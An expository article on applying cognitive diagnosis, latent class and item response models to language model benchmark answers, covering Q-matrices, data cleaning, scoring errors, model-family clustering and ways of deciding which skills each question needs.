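# Cognitive Diagnosis and Latent Class Models for Language Model Benchmarks

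## From a test score to a profile of skills

Cognitive diagnosis is a branch of psychometrics, the science of measuring abilities and traits with tests. Its statistical models, called cognitive diagnosis models (CDMs), use a test taker's right and wrong answers to infer which of several specific skills they have. Researchers developed CDMs largely for education, but in the past few years some have also fitted them to the benchmark answers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A benchmark is a large set of questions with known answers, and it is usually scored with a single number, the share of questions a language model gets right. Latent class models are related to CDMs but are older and less constrained. They sort test takers into hidden groups based on their answers, without a predefined list of skills.

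### Equal totals, different answers

A test of three questions is enough to show what the one number leaves out. Psychometricians call each question an item. Suppose that item 1 needs skill A, item 2 needs skill B, and item 3 needs both. A skill, in this sense, is an unobserved ability that some items require; much of the psychometric literature uses the word "attribute" for it. The table that records which items require which skills is the Q-matrix:

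| | Skill A | Skill B |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Item 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Item 3 | 1 | 1 |

Two language models, U and V, take the test. Their scores, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, form a response matrix, with one row per language model and one column per item:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| V | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

A leaderboard would show U and V tied, but U correctly answered the item that needs only skill A, and V correctly answered the one that needs only skill B. This suggests that U has A but lacks B, and V has B but lacks A, which would also explain why both failed item 3. Written as zeros and ones in the order (A, B), U's mastery profile is (1, 0) and V's is (0, 1). Some methods report a probability or degree of mastery for each skill instead of a yes or no.

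If a language model answered an item correctly exactly when it had the required skills, only four patterns could occur on this test: everything wrong, only item 1 right, only item 2 right, or everything right. No model would score two out of three. In practice, a model can choose the correct option without the required skills (guessing) or miss an item despite having them (slipping), so all eight patterns of right and wrong can occur. Inferring skills from answers therefore requires statistics.

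Pairs like U and V exist on real benchmarks. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares two language models of the same size, OpenBuddy Llama-3-70B and Smaug Llama-3-70B, on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The models scored 64.97% and 64.85%, a gap of seven answers in 5,761. OpenBuddy did better on questions about the order of adjectives, and Smaug did better on logical deductions involving three objects. *From Scores to Skills* (Kuang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, and FinMA, a specialised financial one, had similar accuracy on a set of questions about financial reports. GPT-4o was stronger on calculations such as the net change in cash, and FinMA was stronger on concepts such as total equity.

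Another weakness of the average is that it treats all items as interchangeable, so a right answer to an easy question counts as much as one to a hard question. Federiakin (2025), who points this out in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, traces it to a difference in philosophy between benchmark builders and test developers. Benchmark builders seem to regard their items as a sample of everything the ability covers, which is one reason they write thousands of them. Test developers in education and psychology mostly regard the ability as the cause of the answers, and they accept that they must rule out other causes.

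Cognitive diagnosis treats skills as causes of performance. Anyone who enters a 1 in the Q-matrix is claiming that a test taker without that skill will do worse on that item. For a language model, this need not be a claim about a mind. *Large language model psychometrics*, a review by Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), uses psychological terms only for systematic patterns in a model's outputs, and "skill" can be read the same way.

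### One ability scale

Item response theory (IRT) is the usual first step beyond the average. It places each language model on a continuous ability scale, places each item on the same scale by its difficulty, and turns the gap between the two into a chance of a right answer. In the one-parameter version, also known as the Rasch model, language model $i$ with ability $\theta_i$ answers item $j$ of difficulty $b_j$ correctly with probability

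$$P(X_{ij}=1)=\sigma(\theta_i-b_j), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

When ability equals difficulty the chance is one half; one unit above, it is about 73%. The two-parameter version adds a discrimination $a_j>0$ for each item,

$$P(X_{ij}=1)=\sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i-b_j)\big),$$

and a large $a_j$ means that the chance climbs steeply near $b_j$, so that the item separates stronger from weaker test takers sharply. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, fitted both versions to the answers of about a hundred language models on translated benchmarks, along with a third that adds a floor for guessing.

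These formulas correct for difficulty, but they still treat part of the pattern in U's and V's answers as luck. As Luo and colleagues note, in both versions a language model with a higher $\theta$ has a higher predicted chance of success on every item. Under the one-parameter version, test takers who answer the same items and get the same number right receive the same ability estimate, so U and V stay tied. The two-parameter version weights each right answer by the item's discrimination, so it may put U above V. If it does, it also gives U the better chance on item 2, which V got right and U got wrong.

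IRT also has multidimensional versions, which estimate several abilities at once, each on its own scale. Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) object in *SkillEval* that these scales are hard to interpret and lack identifiability, which means that only one set of parameter values fits the data distribution. Without identifiability, two runs on the same data can return different scales, so no scale has a fixed meaning.

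### Hidden classes, with and without a list of skills

A latent class model replaces the scale with hidden groups, called latent classes. Members of a class all have the same probability of answering a given item correctly, and their actual answers differ only by chance. This assumption, called local independence, means that once a member's class is known, its answer to one item gives no information about its answer to another.

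The sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Neil Henry illustrated the idea behind latent class models in 1968 with 1,000 people and two magazines. In their example, 500 people read the first magazine, 400 read the second, and 260 read both. If the two habits were unrelated, 200 would read both. Education accounts for the whole association. Among the 500 people with more schooling, 80% read the first magazine and 60% read the second. The share who read both is 48%, the product of those two rates, so the habits are unrelated within this group. The same is true of the other 500, where the figures are 20%, 20% and 4%. In a latent class model, nobody has recorded the variable that divides the groups, so the analyst looks for groups that would account for the association in the same way.

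For a test with $J$ items and $M$ classes, the probability of a whole pattern of answers $x_1,\dots,x_J$ is

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_J)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\pi_m\prod_{j=1}^{J}p_{jm}^{x_j}(1-p_{jm})^{1-x_j}.$$

Here $\pi_m$ is the share of test takers in class $m$, and $p_{jm}$ is the chance that a member of that class gets item $j$ right. Local independence lets us multiply the probabilities across items, and we sum over classes because we don't know which class a given test taker belongs to.

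A CDM has the same formula, but its classes come from combinations of skills, as Ma, Ouyang and Xu (2021) show in *Learning Latent and Hierarchical Structures in Cognitive Diagnosis Models*. With $K$ skills, each present or absent, there are $2^K$ possible mastery profiles, and each profile is one class. The Q-matrix constrains the item probabilities so that two profiles that differ only in skills an item does not require have the same probability of a correct answer on that item.

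The toy test has two skills and so four classes. Suppose that a test taker with the required skills answers correctly 90% of the time, that one without them does so 20% of the time, and that half the skills for item 3 are no better than none. The chances of a right answer are then:

| Mastery profile (A, B) | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
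| (0, 1) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| (1, 1) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

An unrestricted latent class model with four classes would have twelve separate probabilities in this table. The Q-matrix cuts them to eight: two for item 1, two for item 2, and up to four for item 3. The all-or-nothing rule for item 3 cuts them to six. A later section compares this rule with alternatives. U's pattern, right on item 1 and wrong on the others, has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.576 under profile (1, 0), but only 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.016 under profile (0, 1). V's pattern reverses the two figures, and the total score discards this difference.

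An analyst could never estimate such a table from only three items. Three items yield eight answer patterns and hence seven independent frequencies, but the analyst would have to estimate six probabilities and three class shares. A larger test eases that problem, but a long list of skills allows too many profiles. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (Liu, Xu and Gu, 2026) uses 28 skills, which allow about 268 million profiles, but covers only 2,765 language models, so most of those profiles must be empty. Analysts can sometimes use theory to rule out profiles in advance. If nobody can have skill B without skill A, the profile (0, 1) is impossible and the toy test has three classes.

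All the work on language models raises the question of which skills or groups exist. An analyst fitting a standard CDM has to supply the list of skills and the Q-matrix, and can get them wrong. A latent class model needs neither, but the groups it yields have no names. A reversed pattern doesn't always reflect a skill, either. Luo and colleagues also found two variants of Mistral 7B whose ranking reversed within a single task depending on whether the correct option was A or C.

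The other question is whether knowing the skills or groups adds information beyond the total score. On the toy test, that depends on how many language models resemble U and V. If every language model had both skills or neither, we could infer the profile from the total, guesses and slips aside, and the profile would add nothing. Real language models may fit this pattern, since one that is good at algebra is often good at geometry too.

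### From wartime surveys to benchmarks

Lazarsfeld laid the foundations of latent structure analysis, which includes latent class models, in two chapters of *Studies in Social Psychology in World War II*. Good methods for fitting these models to data came much later. In *A Conversation with Leo Goodman* (2010), the statistician recalls a colleague saying that the techniques of the previous 25 or 30 years had been unsatisfactory, and that Goodman's work had finally given the subject a statistical foundation.

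Interest in skills grew out of the study of mistakes. In 1983 Kikumi Tatsuoka, then at the University of Illinois, published a method called rule space for detecting pupils who consistently apply a wrong rule. Tatsuoka and Tatsuoka (1987) explained the logic in *Item Response Theory, Latent Classes and Rule Space*. A rule, right or wrong, generates an ideal pattern of answers, such as 1111000 on seven items. A pupil who follows that rule but produces 0111001 has slipped on the first and last items. Pupils whose answers cluster around one ideal pattern form a latent class. The paper also connected IRT, latent classes and rule space algebraically, with IRT as a special case.

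Rule space also introduced the practice of listing what each item requires. In *Exploring the Logic of Tatsuoka's Rule-Space Model for Test Development and Analysis*, Gierl, Leighton and Hunka (2000) use the sum 2½ + 4²⁄₄ as an example. Solving it their way requires adding integers, multiplying integers, converting mixed numbers into improper fractions, and dividing integers. They stress that every later step depends on this list being correct. According to Teachers College's *Kikumi Tatsuoka*, the College Board began using rule space for diagnostic reports alongside SAT scores.

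Rule space classified answer patterns by their position on a map, with ability on one axis and the unusualness of the answers on the other. The educational models that followed give the probability of each answer directly from the mastery profile, as in the table above. *Curriculum Brain* (2026) lists the main ones as DINA (2001), DINO (2006) and G-DINA (2011), which differ in how they combine skills.

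AI researchers had meanwhile been testing machines for decades. Ye and colleagues cite a 1964 program that solved parts of intelligence tests. In an early attempt to bring educational diagnosis to large language models, *Exploring the Cognitive Knowledge Structure of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested three OpenAI systems on 8,453 questions from online courses. The questions were already labeled using Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme that teachers use to classify learning goals. It sorts questions by type of knowledge (factual, conceptual, procedural or "meta") and by mental operation, from remembering up to evaluating. The researchers computed accuracy in each of the twenty resulting categories.

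The overall scores were 0.436 for GPT-3.5, 0.506 for ChatGPT and 0.657 for GPT-4, against 0.746 for real students. The breakdown by subject was more informative because it showed that GPT-4 nearly matched the students in science and mathematics (0.613 against 0.625) but fell far behind in social science (0.732 against 0.924). The correlation between each system's twenty accuracies and the students' rose with each newer system, from 0.262 to 0.396 to 0.474. These correlations should be treated with caution because some of the accuracies were based on a single question and so could only be 0 or 1.

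Zhang and colleagues averaged scores within labelled categories. By the definitions above, this was not yet cognitive diagnosis, because they fitted no response model and made no allowance for guessing or slipping. A table of averages also cannot handle the toy test's item 3, where a wrong answer may come from lacking either skill. Fitting a response model requires many more than three test takers, which public leaderboards now provide. In 2025, Kuang and colleagues diagnosed 30 language models on 70 financial concepts. A year later, Arda and colleagues had a response matrix with 3,811 rows and 9,523 columns.

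## Collecting and cleaning the answers

Every benchmark run produces item-level answers, but evaluators routinely discard them after computing the average, a practice that *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) criticizes. Diagnostic studies therefore rely heavily on a few public archives, and which language models they can describe depends on what those archives contain.

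### The public archives

The main archive is the Open LLM Leaderboard, which Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available language models, started in 2023. According to Hugging Face's *OpenEvals*, the leaderboard tested over 11,000 language models that users submitted. *Open-LLM performances are plateauing, let's make it steep again* (Fourrier, 2024) introduced a second version on 26 June 2024. It used six benchmarks, including BIG-Bench Hard, the hardest level of the MATH problem collection, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. In March 2025, Hugging Face staff member burtenshaw announced that the leaderboard was "retired".

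Liu and colleagues took their MATH answers from this leaderboard. Arda and colleagues used part of RouterEval, Huang and colleagues' 2025 dataset. All five benchmarks in Arda and colleagues' study also appear on the leaderboard's second version, so the two studies may share many test takers. Neither these studies nor Kuang and colleagues' 2025 study of financial concepts can include a language model released in 2026. Most of the test takers in the two large studies are open models and user-made variants of them, so their profiles are not direct evidence about the strongest systems of 2026.

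HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) is a Stanford project that also covers closed systems. Stanford NLP hosts HELM's raw runs in separate folders for each task and language model, and the folders from March 2024 include GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. A newer repository, OpenEval, converts records from HELM and other sources to a common format. It covers more than 160,000 items and 444 language models, but each dataset has answers from only 11 to 252 of those language models. If all the items and language models were put in a single matrix, OpenEval's 10.7 million answers would fill at most about 15% of it. An analyst who pools such data has to leave missing answers blank, because a zero would count an unasked question as a wrong answer. Arda and colleagues' 36 million records, by contrast, fill every cell of their matrix.

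Researchers are still collecting new answers. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, published in August 2026, covers 192 language models and more than 5,000 safety questions, though it fits IRT rather than a CDM. One use of its method is to detect when a provider has changed a language model without telling users. If the change happens during data collection, one row of the matrix mixes answers from two versions of the model.

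### Which items and language models to drop

Liu and colleagues started with 4,491 language models and 1,324 items. They removed 38% of the models and 32% of the items because less than 5% of their answers were correct, which left 2,765 models and 903 items.

Such items are dropped because a question that every language model fails, or that every one answers correctly, cannot separate the models that have a skill from those that lack it. If a share $p$ of the answers to an item is right, the variance of its scores is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when half the answers are right and 0.0475 when 5% or 95% are. Rows have the same problem, because the test cannot distinguish between language models with perfect scores, which presumably all have every skill on the list.

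Liu and colleagues' rule trims only the bottom of the range, which probably did little harm on their data, where only 26% of answers were right. The top matters more on an easier benchmark or with stronger test takers. Hugging Face explained when it introduced the leaderboard's second version that language models had reached human baselines on several of the old benchmarks. The position paper behind OpenEval describes a worse case, in which RealToxicityPrompts, a test of toxic output, could no longer distinguish between several versions of GPT by 2023, but researchers were still using it widely after 2024.

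Dropping rows also changes the population. Liu and colleagues' results describe language models that can solve at least a few very hard mathematics problems, so average mastery is probably higher in their sample than on the whole leaderboard. Dropping the columns for the hardest items changes what mastery means, because a language model can then count as having a skill without being assessed on the problems that test it most severely.

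The order of the two cuts can change which language models are kept. A model with 60 right answers out of 1,324 scores 4.5%, so a 5% rule removes it. If the analyst first removes 421 items that the model failed, it scores 60 out of 903, or 6.6%, and stays. A suitable threshold also depends on the type of question. Blind guessing on four-option questions gives about 25%, so a 5% rule would remove almost nothing. An item that models answer correctly far less than 25% of the time may have the wrong answer key.

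Low scores can also come from faulty scoring. On the Open LLM Leaderboard's MATH test, a language model had to end its solution with a fixed sentence containing the answer. The scoring program often missed answers that were worded differently, and it mishandled some sets, intervals and matrices. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that rescoring 3,751 language models with a new program raised the average score by 4.66 points, or 61 problems. Scores for the Qwen family more than doubled. DeepSeek scores almost tripled because DeepSeek models usually put the answer in a box that the old program could not read.

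For cognitive diagnosis, the uneven spread of these errors across subjects is a bigger problem than their size. The largest gains were in algebra (8.27 points) and prealgebra (6.93), which Hugging Face attributes to the many answers in those subjects that are sets or matrices. A CDM fitted to the old scores could classify a language model as weak in algebra because of a fault in the scoring program, and a 5% cut-off could remove capable models. Liu and colleagues used the same 1,324 problems but do not mention in their description of the data which program scored the answers.

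Extreme scores do not identify every useless item either. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, fitted two-parameter IRT to MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. For 3,697 questions, about a quarter, the estimated discrimination was zero, meaning that the chance of a right answer did not rise with ability. These included 667 of the 1,534 questions in professional law but only 5 of the 193 in high school government and politics. The method does not allow negative discrimination, so questions that stronger language models get wrong more often than weaker ones also end up at zero. A wrong answer key can cause stronger models to do worse in this way. Takayama and Shimizu kept all these items in the analysis as constants instead of deleting them, which at least leaves them visible.

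### Relatives in the sample

A leaderboard with thousands of rows has fewer independent test takers than rows, because many entries are fine-tunes (further-trained copies of a base model), merges (combinations of several models' weights) or quantizations (copies that store the weights less precisely). *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls this pseudo-replication. It makes estimates look more precise than they are and pulls the results towards the largest model families.

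Suppose 300 fine-tunes of one base model all fail the same geometry question because of a gap in the base model's training data. The response model treats these failures as 300 independent observations. If the fine-tunes also share a failure in algebra, the two skills will appear correlated, although the evidence comes from a single base model.

Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this. With $N$ observations in clusters of size $m$, and a correlation $\rho$ between members of the same cluster, the effective sample size for estimating an average is

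$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Gemini models, gives an example of this. Its 8,830 responses came from only 350 prompts, about 25 responses to each, with a correlation of 0.171 between responses to the same prompt. The effective sample size was therefore about 1,716, and the original confidence intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow. The same arithmetic applies when the clusters are model families instead of prompts. If Liu and colleagues' 2,765 language models came from 50 families of equal size with the same correlation, the effective sample size would be about 270. Both the number of families and the correlation are hypothetical here, and a CDM estimates much more than an average, so the figure only illustrates how much clustering can reduce the effective size of a large sample.

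There is evidence that related language models resemble each other. Hardy and colleagues found that a model's contributor accounted for about 9% of the variation in leaderboard scores, compared with 4% for its architecture and 2% for the type of tuning. "Contributor" is a loose category that also reflects differences in training data and documentation. Takayama and Shimizu found a family pattern in the models' answers. When they plotted estimated ability against the average probability of the correct option, the models fell into separate curved bands, one of which consisted mainly of models derived from Mistral.

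An analyst who doesn't know how the language models are related can look for near-duplicates by comparing failures. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) includes two simple measures among its baselines. One is the correlation between two language models' failures, and the other is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items both failed by the number at least one failed. In the toy test, U failed items 2 and 3 and V failed items 1 and 3, so their index is 1/3. On a hard benchmark, the index should be compared with the value expected by chance, because two unrelated language models that each fail a random 90% of items will have an index of about 0.82. Correlation corrects for this, but items that are hard for everyone still make all test takers look alike.

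Keeping only one language model per family is the crudest remedy, and it discards comparisons between a base model and its fine-tunes, which may be the point of the study. The analyst can instead give each family a fixed total weight, or estimate uncertainty by resampling whole families. Hardy and colleagues added a contributor effect to their response model. Liu and colleagues used a record of each language model's base to compare families, but their fitting criterion still treats every row as a separate test taker.

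A shortage of independent test takers also affects the choice of response model. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated 18,000 conditions based on six benchmarks. Classical estimation methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks, while faster methods could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few language models or their abilities did not follow a bell curve. These results are for IRT. A CDM does not need abilities to follow a bell curve, but it must still estimate its item probabilities from the same limited set of test takers.

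### One answer, several answers or a probability

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes it always choose the most probable next word, which removes most of the randomness but not all. Takayama and Shimizu cite a finding that GPT-4 Turbo returned different probabilities for identical queries even at temperature zero.

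Repeated sampling reduces this noise. If the chance of a right answer is 0.6, the standard deviation is 0.49 for a single 0-or-1 score and 0.22 for the average of five independent runs. Repeating the question helps to distinguish an occasional slip from a question that the language model consistently gets wrong. It does not address sensitivity to the wording or the order of the options, because these stay the same on every run.

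Repeated runs of a language model on the same question belong in the same cell of the matrix. Entering them as new columns would violate local independence, because answers to the same question share its quirks. Entering them as new rows would treat one model as several independent test takers. Takayama and Shimizu point out that Ebara and colleagues (2026) counted repeated runs as simulated respondents when comparing four language models with three physicians on medical ethics questions. More runs make a language model's score more precise, but they do not add test takers from which to estimate the items.

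Multiple-choice questions allow a third option, which is to score the probability that the language model assigns to the correct answer. If the model gives the correct answer 0.4 and each of the three others 0.2, the right/wrong score is 1, because the correct answer is the most probable, while the probability score is 0.4. Many systems cannot provide a probability score, because some providers do not release probabilities and a language model that reasons at length before answering has no direct probability for each answer.

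Takayama and Shimizu's study, posted in November 2026, combines both kinds of score in a two-parameter IRT model. If $\mu_{ij}$ is the expected score of language model $i$ on item $j$, each observed score $y_{ij}$ contributes

$$y_{ij}\log\mu_{ij}+(1-y_{ij})\log(1-\mu_{ij})$$

to the quantity that the method maximises. For a score of 0 or 1 this is the ordinary log-likelihood. For a fraction it is only a working formula, but it still pulls $\mu_{ij}$ towards the observed score. The combination is legitimate if both kinds of score have the same expected value.

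In simulations where that assumption held, probability scores were more informative than right/wrong scores. Adding 50 test takers with probability scores to 100 with right/wrong scores improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 with right/wrong scores. Adding test takers with right/wrong scores to a group with probability scores at first made the estimates worse, because the method gave the noisier right/wrong scores equal weight.

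The real data did not meet the assumption as well. Takayama and Shimizu merged MMLU records for 6,465 language models found only on the Open LLM Leaderboard, 57 found only in HELM and 22 found in both. The leaderboard supplied probabilities, while HELM supplied right/wrong scores for answers generated at temperature zero with a different prompt format. For the 22 shared language models, the HELM records tended to give higher abilities. When they converted the leaderboard's probabilities into right/wrong scores by taking the most probable option, average accuracy came much closer to HELM's. The type of score therefore explains a good part of the shift, as in the example with 0.4. The remaining differences varied in size and direction between language models and subjects, and may have been caused by the prompts or by slightly different versions of the same language model.

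Combining the sources did not make the ability estimates for the 22 more precise either. With the item parameters held fixed, the typical standard error was 0.126 from the leaderboard's probabilities alone, 0.502 from HELM alone and 0.175 from both, on a scale where the leaderboard's language models have a standard deviation of 1. The merger did put closed systems such as GPT-4 on the same scale as the open ones, but that scale is hard to trust while the shift remains. A CDM fitted to a similar mixture could assign extra skills to the HELM test takers because of how HELM recorded their answers.

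### A checklist for a response matrix

- **Test takers:** look for names, versions and release dates, and check that the claims do not extend to newer or different systems.
- **Scoring:** read a sample of answers marked wrong, especially from families with surprisingly low scores.
- **Exclusions:** compare the matrix before and after cleaning, and find out the thresholds, the order of the cuts and which skills lost items.
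- **Extremes:** count the items and language models near the ceiling as well as those near zero.
- **Relatives:** count base families as well as rows, and see whether the main results survive when each family has equal weight.
- **Conditions:** check that every row comes from the same prompts, settings and type of score. If not, look for language models tested under both sets of conditions.
- **Repeats and blanks:** make sure that repeated runs do not count as extra test takers and that missing answers do not count as wrong.

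## Deciding which skills each question needs

Before fitting a CDM, the analyst has to specify in the Q-matrix which skills each item needs. *Optimizing Large-Scale Mathematical Assessments* (Effatpanah, Kunina-Habenicht and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between adding a skill that an item does not need and leaving out one that it does. Either mistake can distort the estimated item probabilities and put test takers in the wrong class.

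A single wrong entry can change which skills a language model appears to have. Suppose the analyst of the toy test records item 3 as needing only skill A, when it also needs B. Language model U got item 1 right and the other two wrong. If U has only skill A, the response model now gives it a 90% chance of getting item 3 right, so U's pattern has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.072. If U has neither skill, the probability is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.128. The most likely profile for U is now (0, 0), so the analyst would infer that U lacks skill A even though it got item 1 right. A real analysis would also estimate the response model's probabilities, and part of the mistake would then appear as a high slipping rate on item 3.

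### Asking experts

Test developers usually get their list of skills from subject experts, from earlier research, or from watching people think aloud as they solve the questions. Kuang and colleagues used experts for FinCDM, their framework for diagnosing financial language models. They took 70 concepts, such as fixed assets and liabilities, from the syllabus of China's exam for certified public accountants. An undergraduate, a master's student and an associate professor specialising in finance then wrote three new questions for each concept, 210 in all. Their guidelines required each question to test only one concept.

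For each question, the two annotators who had not written it checked whether it fitted its concept. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.937, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This is very high, but the annotators knew which concept the question's writer had in mind, and confirming a label is easier than choosing one. In a second round, the same annotators chose labels from the list of 70. They again agreed almost completely, but they had already seen the questions.

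Kuang and colleagues also had five outside auditing experts label six questions without seeing the original concepts, and 28 of the 30 labels matched the originals. This is encouraging, but the six questions came from only two concepts, so the check provides little evidence about the other 68 concepts.

### Having a language model tag the questions

Expert labeling is slow, and *A Framework for Human-AI Q-Matrix Refinement* (2026) lists the inability to keep up with fast-growing question banks among the method's main limitations. Arda and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, to name two to four skills for each of 9,523 questions from five benchmarks. Each skill had to be a phrase of five to ten words combining a mental process with a subject, such as "factoring higher degree polynomials over integers". The prompt banned vague labels like "problem solving", along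 with any label that would fit more than 15% of a benchmark's questions.

The tagger produced 13,276 different phrases. Each appeared about twice on average, too rarely to be estimated as a separate skill. Arda and colleagues therefore turned every phrase into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and merged neighbouring phrases until 100 clusters remained. Each cluster is a skill in their Q-matrix, and an item needs that skill if at least one of its phrases falls into the cluster. Items need 1.5 skills on average, because several phrases for the same item often ended up in the same cluster.

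Some of the clusters group dissimilar questions. One is named for the truthfulness of nested statements and covers 1,880 items, but its two printed examples are a puzzle about who is lying and a question about causal judgement.

Three annotators with master's degrees in engineering checked a sample of 780 skill assignments, with up to ten questions for each skill. They read the question and the name of the skill, and judged whether answering the question required that skill. They accepted 652 (83.6%) by majority vote. The full table has about 14,000 assignments, so if the same error rate held throughout, more than 2,000 would be wrong.

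This check cannot find missing skills, as Arda and colleagues acknowledge, because the annotators saw only the skills the table already assigned to each question. Omissions could easily be the bigger problem. The table has nearly 940,000 zeros, and if 1% of them should be ones, more than 9,000 requirements are missing. To find them, annotators would have to check a sample of zeros too, preferably for skills close to those already assigned, since most zeros chosen at random would be obviously correct.

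A tagger given only the question also has to work out how to solve it. To test how much this matters, Arda and colleagues ran the tagger with and without the reference solution on 2,470 problems from MATH and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They measured the word overlap between the two sets of labels with the Jaccard index. It was 0.37, against 0.73 between two runs without the solution, so adding the solution changed the labels much more than rerunning the tagger did.

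It is unclear which labels are better. A second language model, acting as judge, chose consistently on 357 of 600 items, and picked the labels made without the solution on 50.4% of those. It chose those labels more often on MATH and the solution-based ones more often on GPQA. The comparison also covers only the phrases, before clustering. Two differently worded phrases can land in the same cluster, so the effect on the Q-matrix may be smaller than 0.37 suggests. Nor does a reference solution settle which skills a question needs, because a language model may solve the problem another way.

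*Reasoning-Trace Analysis Using Large Language Models for Interpretable Q-Matrix Construction* (2026) reviews studies that compare Q-matrices drafted by language models with expert ones on tests for people. In one study, ChatGPT-4o's Q-matrices matched the experts' on most entries. In another, on a reading test, agreement varied substantially between language models and was lower for newer versions. Matching most entries is weak evidence of quality when most entries are zero. A blank table would agree with Arda and colleagues' table on about 98.5% of cells. The review also notes that an expert table is a specification, not the truth, so analysts should test both kinds against actual answers.

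### Grouping questions by their text

Liu and colleagues embedded the questions together with their solutions. They grouped the problems in Level 5 of the MATH benchmark, its hardest level, into 28 clusters of at least ten, with a penalty for merging problems across the benchmark's seven subject areas. They then used Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, to summarise the skills in each cluster, and compared its summaries with typical keywords from the problems.

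Each problem belongs to exactly one cluster, so this first draft assigns every problem a single skill, which is implausible for competition mathematics. Problems with similar wording can also require different methods. Two of the skills have nearly the same name, "Complex Numbers and Roots" and "Nonlinear Root and Complex Numbers", probably because the penalty separated related problems from different subject areas.

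The three routes produced tables of very different shapes:

| | Experts | Tagging | Text embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the skills | Exam syllabus | Phrases written by a language model | Clusters of questions and solutions |
| Items | 210 | 9,523 | 903 |
| Skills | 70 | 100 | 28 |
| Average items per skill | 3 | 139 | 32 in the first draft |
| Human check | Two reviewers for every item | 780 sampled assignments | Researchers' comments on 45 items |

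### How many skills?

Algebra could be treated as one skill or divided into twenty. To find the best number of clusters, Arda and colleagues refitted their response model with between 50 and 500 of them and measured how well each version predicted answers to new items. They used AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher predicted probability of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC stayed between 0.716 and 0.721, with no trend as the number of clusters increased.

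Predictive fit barely changed with the number of clusters. Arda and colleagues chose 100 because the clusters were still easy to name and the response model needed far fewer parameters than with 500. Fit may have changed so little because language models that are strong in one skill tend to be strong in most others, in which case almost any division of the questions would predict about equally well.

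The number of skills still affects what a profile means. A broad skill such as "algebra" can hide the differences the analyst wants to find, while a narrow one may be tested by too few items. Even with 100 skills, 36% of Arda and colleagues' clusters had fewer than ten items. FinCDM has only three questions per concept. On four-option questions, a language model guessing at random would get at least two out of three right about 16% of the time.

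How the skill profile will be used is a better guide than model fit to how finely to divide the skills. Someone deciding what training data to add may need to distinguish factoring from solving inequalities, which requires writing enough items for both. A few broad skills will probably do for someone choosing a language model for an accounting office.

### Letting the answers change the table

Language models' answers can reveal mistakes in a draft Q-matrix. If models that have a skill do much better on an item than otherwise similar models that lack it, the item may need that skill. Liu and colleagues used this idea to revise their 28 clusters. Their algorithm, explained in a later section, estimates the mastery profiles and the Q-matrix together. It can change any entry, but it starts with a 90% probability that each draft entry is right.

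Their paper discusses three examples in detail. One is a sum of powers of the imaginary unit $i$, for which the draft listed a skill involving complex numbers, and the algorithm kept it. Another problem asks for the smallest distance between the origin and a parabola. The draft listed only "Range of Functions", and the algorithm added "Solve Equations", which is sensible because the solution ends by finding where $(x^2-16)^2=0$.

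The third example is less convincing. In this problem, $x^2+ax+b=0$ shares a root with $ax^2+bx+1=0$, and the solver has to find every possible value of $a+b$. The algorithm replaced complex numbers with "Solve Equations" and "Range of Functions". Liu and colleagues defend the change by saying that the solution involves no explicit calculation with complex numbers. But one of the two answers, $a+b=2$, arises only when the common root is not a real number, so someone who ignored complex roots would miss it.

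An appendix lists 45 problems, which Liu and colleagues chose to cover all 28 skills. The algorithm left 14 of them unchanged, added skills to 29, and replaced the original skill in 2. Some additions are plainly wrong. For example, the algorithm added "Game Theory with Integers" to the problem "What is the sum of all the odd integers between 500 and 700?", which is an arithmetic series. Liu and colleagues call this tag noise. The algorithm also added six skills to a problem about the determinant of a matrix, including game theory and word problems with percentages. Liu and colleagues defend only one of the six, polynomial functions.

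Elsewhere they accept the same game-theory tag on a problem about the domain of a square-root function, interpreting it as strategic reasoning about distances. Since the same tag can be treated as noise on one problem and insight on another, a plausible explanation after the fact is weak evidence that a problem needs the skill.

The starting assumption is easy to override, which helps to explain the noise. With a 90% prior, the algorithm favours adding a skill if doing so improves the log-likelihood, its measure of fit, by more than $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. This is less than 0.001 per model when spread over 2,765 language models, so a quirk of one large model family could be enough to add a skill.

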